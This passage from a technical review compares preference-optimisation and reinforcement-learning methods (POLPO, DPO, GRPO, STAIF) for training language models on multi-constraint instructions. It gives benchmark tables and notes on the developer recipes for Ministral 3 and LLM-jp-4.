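The four letters can be ordered in 24 ways, and three of those orders agree with the dominance relations: 1-2-3-4, 1-3-2-4 and 3-1-2-4. The POLPO loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of those three orders. Training raises that total without specifying which of the first three places Letter 3 should take. With a single comparison, the loss is the same as the ordinary DPO loss.

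A developer could also run DPO on the four dominated pairs in this group. At the start of training, DPO would push the letters in the proportions 2, 0, 1 and −3, and POLPO would push them in proportions of about 1.8, 0.2, 1 and −3. The two methods begin in nearly the same direction here, so POLPO's more elaborate loss may add little when the pairs already respect dominance.

### Results on instructions with hard constraints

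For their main instruction-following experiment, Yamashita and colleagues used training data released by Pyatkin and colleagues, with one to five hard constraints per prompt. They call this dataset IFM5 and held out 2,000 prompts for testing. They also trained separate models on MulDimIF. In both cases they started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and sampled 16 responses per prompt.

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of instruction accuracy, in percent, over three training runs. GDPO standardises the verdicts on each constraint separately before averaging them. GraphDPO uses the same dominance relations as POLPO but a different loss.

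| Training | IFM5, all prompts | IFM5, five constraints | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 27.1 | 3.7 | 57.3 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 19.8 ± 2.6 | 88.3 ± 0.2 |
| GRPO, averaged reward | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 20.5 ± 1.1 | 89.1 ± 1.0 |
| GDPO | 56.8 ± 0.3 | 20.7 ± 1.3 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| GraphDPO | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 24.4 ± 2.7 | 89.7 ± 0.8 |
| DPO on dominated pairs | 61.0 ± 0.6 | 25.2 ± 3.0 | 89.0 ± 0.4 |
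| POLPO | 61.3 ± 0.2 | 26.2 ± 3.5 | 90.1 ± 0.7 |

On IFM5, POLPO scores 4.2 points higher than the averaged reward. That is about four standard errors, though the spread is only roughly estimated from three runs. Its lead on MulDimIF is one point, which could easily be chance. DPO on dominated pairs matches POLPO on IFM5 and scores about a point lower on MulDimIF.

Most groups of responses on IFM5 contained none of the conflicts that an average hides. Yamashita and colleagues sorted the groups that the untrained model produced. On IFM5, all the responses met the same constraints in 52% of groups, and in another 39%, dominance ranked any two responses that differed. Counting the constraints met gives the same ranking as dominance in all of these groups. The two methods can disagree in only 9% of groups on IFM5, compared with 31% on MulDimIF, where the gain was smaller. MulDimIF scores near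 90% left less room for improvement, but the pattern still suggests that something besides the ranking rule helped on IFM5.

One possible explanation is the form of the loss. GRPO averages over the tokens of a response, while POLPO and DPO add up their log-probabilities, so long responses carry more weight in their updates. Another possible explanation is the learning rate. Every method used the same rate on the instruction data, but when the researchers tuned it on programming problems, POLPO's best rate was up to five times GRPO's.

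Comparing POLPO with a version that ranks responses by count would separate the effect of the ranking rule from that of the loss, but Yamashita and colleagues report this comparison only for programming. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, ranking by dominance instead of by count raised the share of fully correct programs from 42.0% to 44.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 67.4% to 67.9% for one with 4 billion. The count-based runs varied by about two points, so the evidence for the ranking rule is modest.

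With IF-CRITIC's scores, GRPO did much better than DPO, but only GRPO kept sampling during training. Here, DPO also used fresh responses at every step, and it scored 3.9 points higher than GRPO with an averaged reward on IFM5 and about the same on MulDimIF. Fresh samples may therefore explain more of GRPO's earlier advantage than training without pairs does. On MBPP, however, the smaller model scored higher with GRPO (42.5%) than with DPO on dominated pairs (39.7%).

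Sampling throughout training takes a lot of compute. A run of 400 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, produces about 410,000 responses, more than twice the 185,000 that Wen and colleagues scored to build DPO data for one model. Programs can check that many with little compute, but a model judge would have to run on every response. POLPO's loss accounts for at most 0.12% of the time for a training step on the instruction data.

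### When a constraint competes with the task

MathIF combines math problems with one to three constraints on the answer. Yamashita and colleagues treated a correct solution as one more item in the list of verdicts, and trained Qwen3-0.6B once with each method. These are the percentages on its 420 problems when the model answered without a separate reasoning phase:

| Training | All constraints met | Correct solution | Both |
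|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 31.2 | 13.8 | 5.7 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 55.7 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| GRPO, averaged reward | 76.0 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
| POLPO | 81.4 | 26.9 | 21.4 |

Switching from the all-or-nothing reward to the average raised constraint following by 20 points and lowered mathematical accuracy by 4. An average would reward that trade-off, since a response can gain as much from avoiding commas as from solving the problem. POLPO raised constraint following and lowered mathematical accuracy even further. Dominance never ranks a well-formatted wrong answer above a badly formatted right one, but it still rewards better formatting among wrong answers, which may be easier to learn than solving the problem. But when the model reasoned before answering, the average beat the all-or-nothing reward on mathematics too (38.8% against 27.1%), so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

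### Dominance with an unreliable judge

All these experiments used programs as judges. Judging errors affect dominance differently from a count, because a single wrong verdict can make two responses incomparable. In the earlier example of letters with true totals of 5 and 4, a count gave the right label 64% of the time and reversed it 10% of the time. Under the same assumptions, dominance gives the right label 55% of the time, reverses it 5% of the time and gives no comparison 40% of the time. Dominance discards more pairs, but a smaller share of those it keeps are wrong, so it may suit a developer with plenty of samples and a mediocre judge.

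### Preferences for tone, rewards for word counts

Soft constraints may need different training from hard ones. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that judging a requirement such as an encouraging tone means comparing responses, while code can check whether the output is valid JSON, a standard data format. Their method therefore trains in two stages, first using preference optimisation for soft constraints and then GRPO for hard ones.

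They built about 31,000 instructions, 70% of them in Chinese and the rest in English, with an average of 7.8 constraints. GPT-4.1 or Doubao 1.8, a commercial model from ByteDance, wrote one chosen response and three rejected ones for each. The rejected responses answer altered instructions, much as in MuSC. One version drops half of the soft constraints, another drops them all, and the third reverses them. The loss raises the probability that the chosen response $y^+$ comes first among the four:

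$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(y^+)}}{e^{s(y^+)} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{s(y_i^-)}}$$

In the second stage, the model writes 16 responses to each instruction, and each response's reward is the share of hard constraints it satisfies, as checked by programs. Separating hard constraints from soft ones keeps a pleasant tone from making up for a missing telephone number, but satisfying one hard constraint can still make up for failing another. Hong and colleagues mention an all-or-nothing reward as future work.

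They tested each of the two stages without the other. They measured strict instruction accuracy on IFEval and IFBench, and instruction accuracy on CFBench, where GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B: IFBench | Qwen2.5-7B: CFBench | Tulu3-8B: IFEval | Tulu3-8B: IFBench | Tulu3-8B: CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 69.4 | 24.4 | 44 | 68.3 | 22.1 | 29 |
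| preferences only | 79.4 | 38.4 | 46 | 80.1 | 35.0 | 33 |
| rewards only | 80.2 | 37.8 | 45 | 85.1 | 42.2 | 33 |
| both stages | 87.0 | 44.2 | 51 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 35 |

Using both stages gives better results than either alone on every benchmark. But the preference stage, meant to teach soft constraints, raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points on IFEval and IFBench, which contain only hard ones. This may be because Hong and colleagues checked the hard constraints in the chosen responses and regenerated those that failed, but describe no such check for the rejected responses. The pairs could therefore differ in word count and format as well as tone, so this first stage doesn't isolate the effect of training on soft constraints.

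Using three rejected responses instead of one also helped, raising the full method's scores for Qwen from 85.0 to 87.0 on IFEval and from 46 to 51 on CFBench. The extra responses add both more data and different kinds of violation, and this comparison doesn't show which matters.

Hong and colleagues then compared the separation with training on all constraints together. For Qwen, strict instruction accuracy was:

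| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all constraints | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| RLVR on all constraints | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| DPO, then RLVR, on all constraints | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| separate stages | 87.0 | 44.2 |

RLVR beat DPO on both benchmarks, and combining the two did better still on IFEval. The DPO responses came from larger models, whereas RLVR trained the model on its own responses, so the comparison again can't separate the effect of the feedback's form from the effect of where the responses came from. Separating the constraints added another 2.5 points on IFEval and 3.1 on IFBench, or about 14 and 9 prompts. Each number comes from one training run, and the researchers chose their checkpoints by IFEval score, which makes the IFEval results somewhat optimistic. The comparison also leaves out CFBench, the only one of the three benchmarks with soft constraints.

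Hong and colleagues never ran the reward stage before the preference stage, so their results support using both stages but don't show that soft constraints have to come first.

### What developers report

Mistral uses the opposite order for some of its models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small open-weight models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. To train the reasoning versions, the developers first ran GRPO on mathematics, code and visual problems, then on general prompts. For each general prompt, they generated a list of separate criteria. A model judged each response against the list, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met. They finished with online DPO to bring the models closer to users' preferences.

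The online DPO stage compares whole responses. The current model writes two, and a reward model trained on pairs estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. The developers weight each response by its probability of being preferred. In its simplest form, with $d$ as the difference between the implicit rewards, such a loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

If the reward model is nearly undecided between two letters, with $p = 0.55$, the first update is a tenth as strong as it would be with an ordinary label. This weakens the effect of misleading pairs when the reward model is unsure about them, but the label still doesn't identify which constraint each letter broke. The developers trained the versions without a reasoning phase this way straight after supervised fine-tuning. They report that online preference optimisation matched human preferences significantly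 better than its offline form, and that it helped suppress endless repetition because they automatically treated any response stuck in a loop as the loser.

The Japanese LLM-jp-4 models were also trained with DPO, on the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, built training data only with models whose open-source licences were compatible with their own release, which excluded OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. That policy would rule out BMC, RPO and STAIF as originally run, since all three relied on GPT models. A developer could substitute an open judge or editor, but the results might differ from the published ones.

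Neither recipe uses constraint-level pairs. This is weak evidence against such pairs, because the developers were training general assistants, and a single overall score also covers helpfulness, accuracy and style. Mistral's use of separate criteria shows that constraint-level scores have been used to train released models, as a reward in reinforcement learning.
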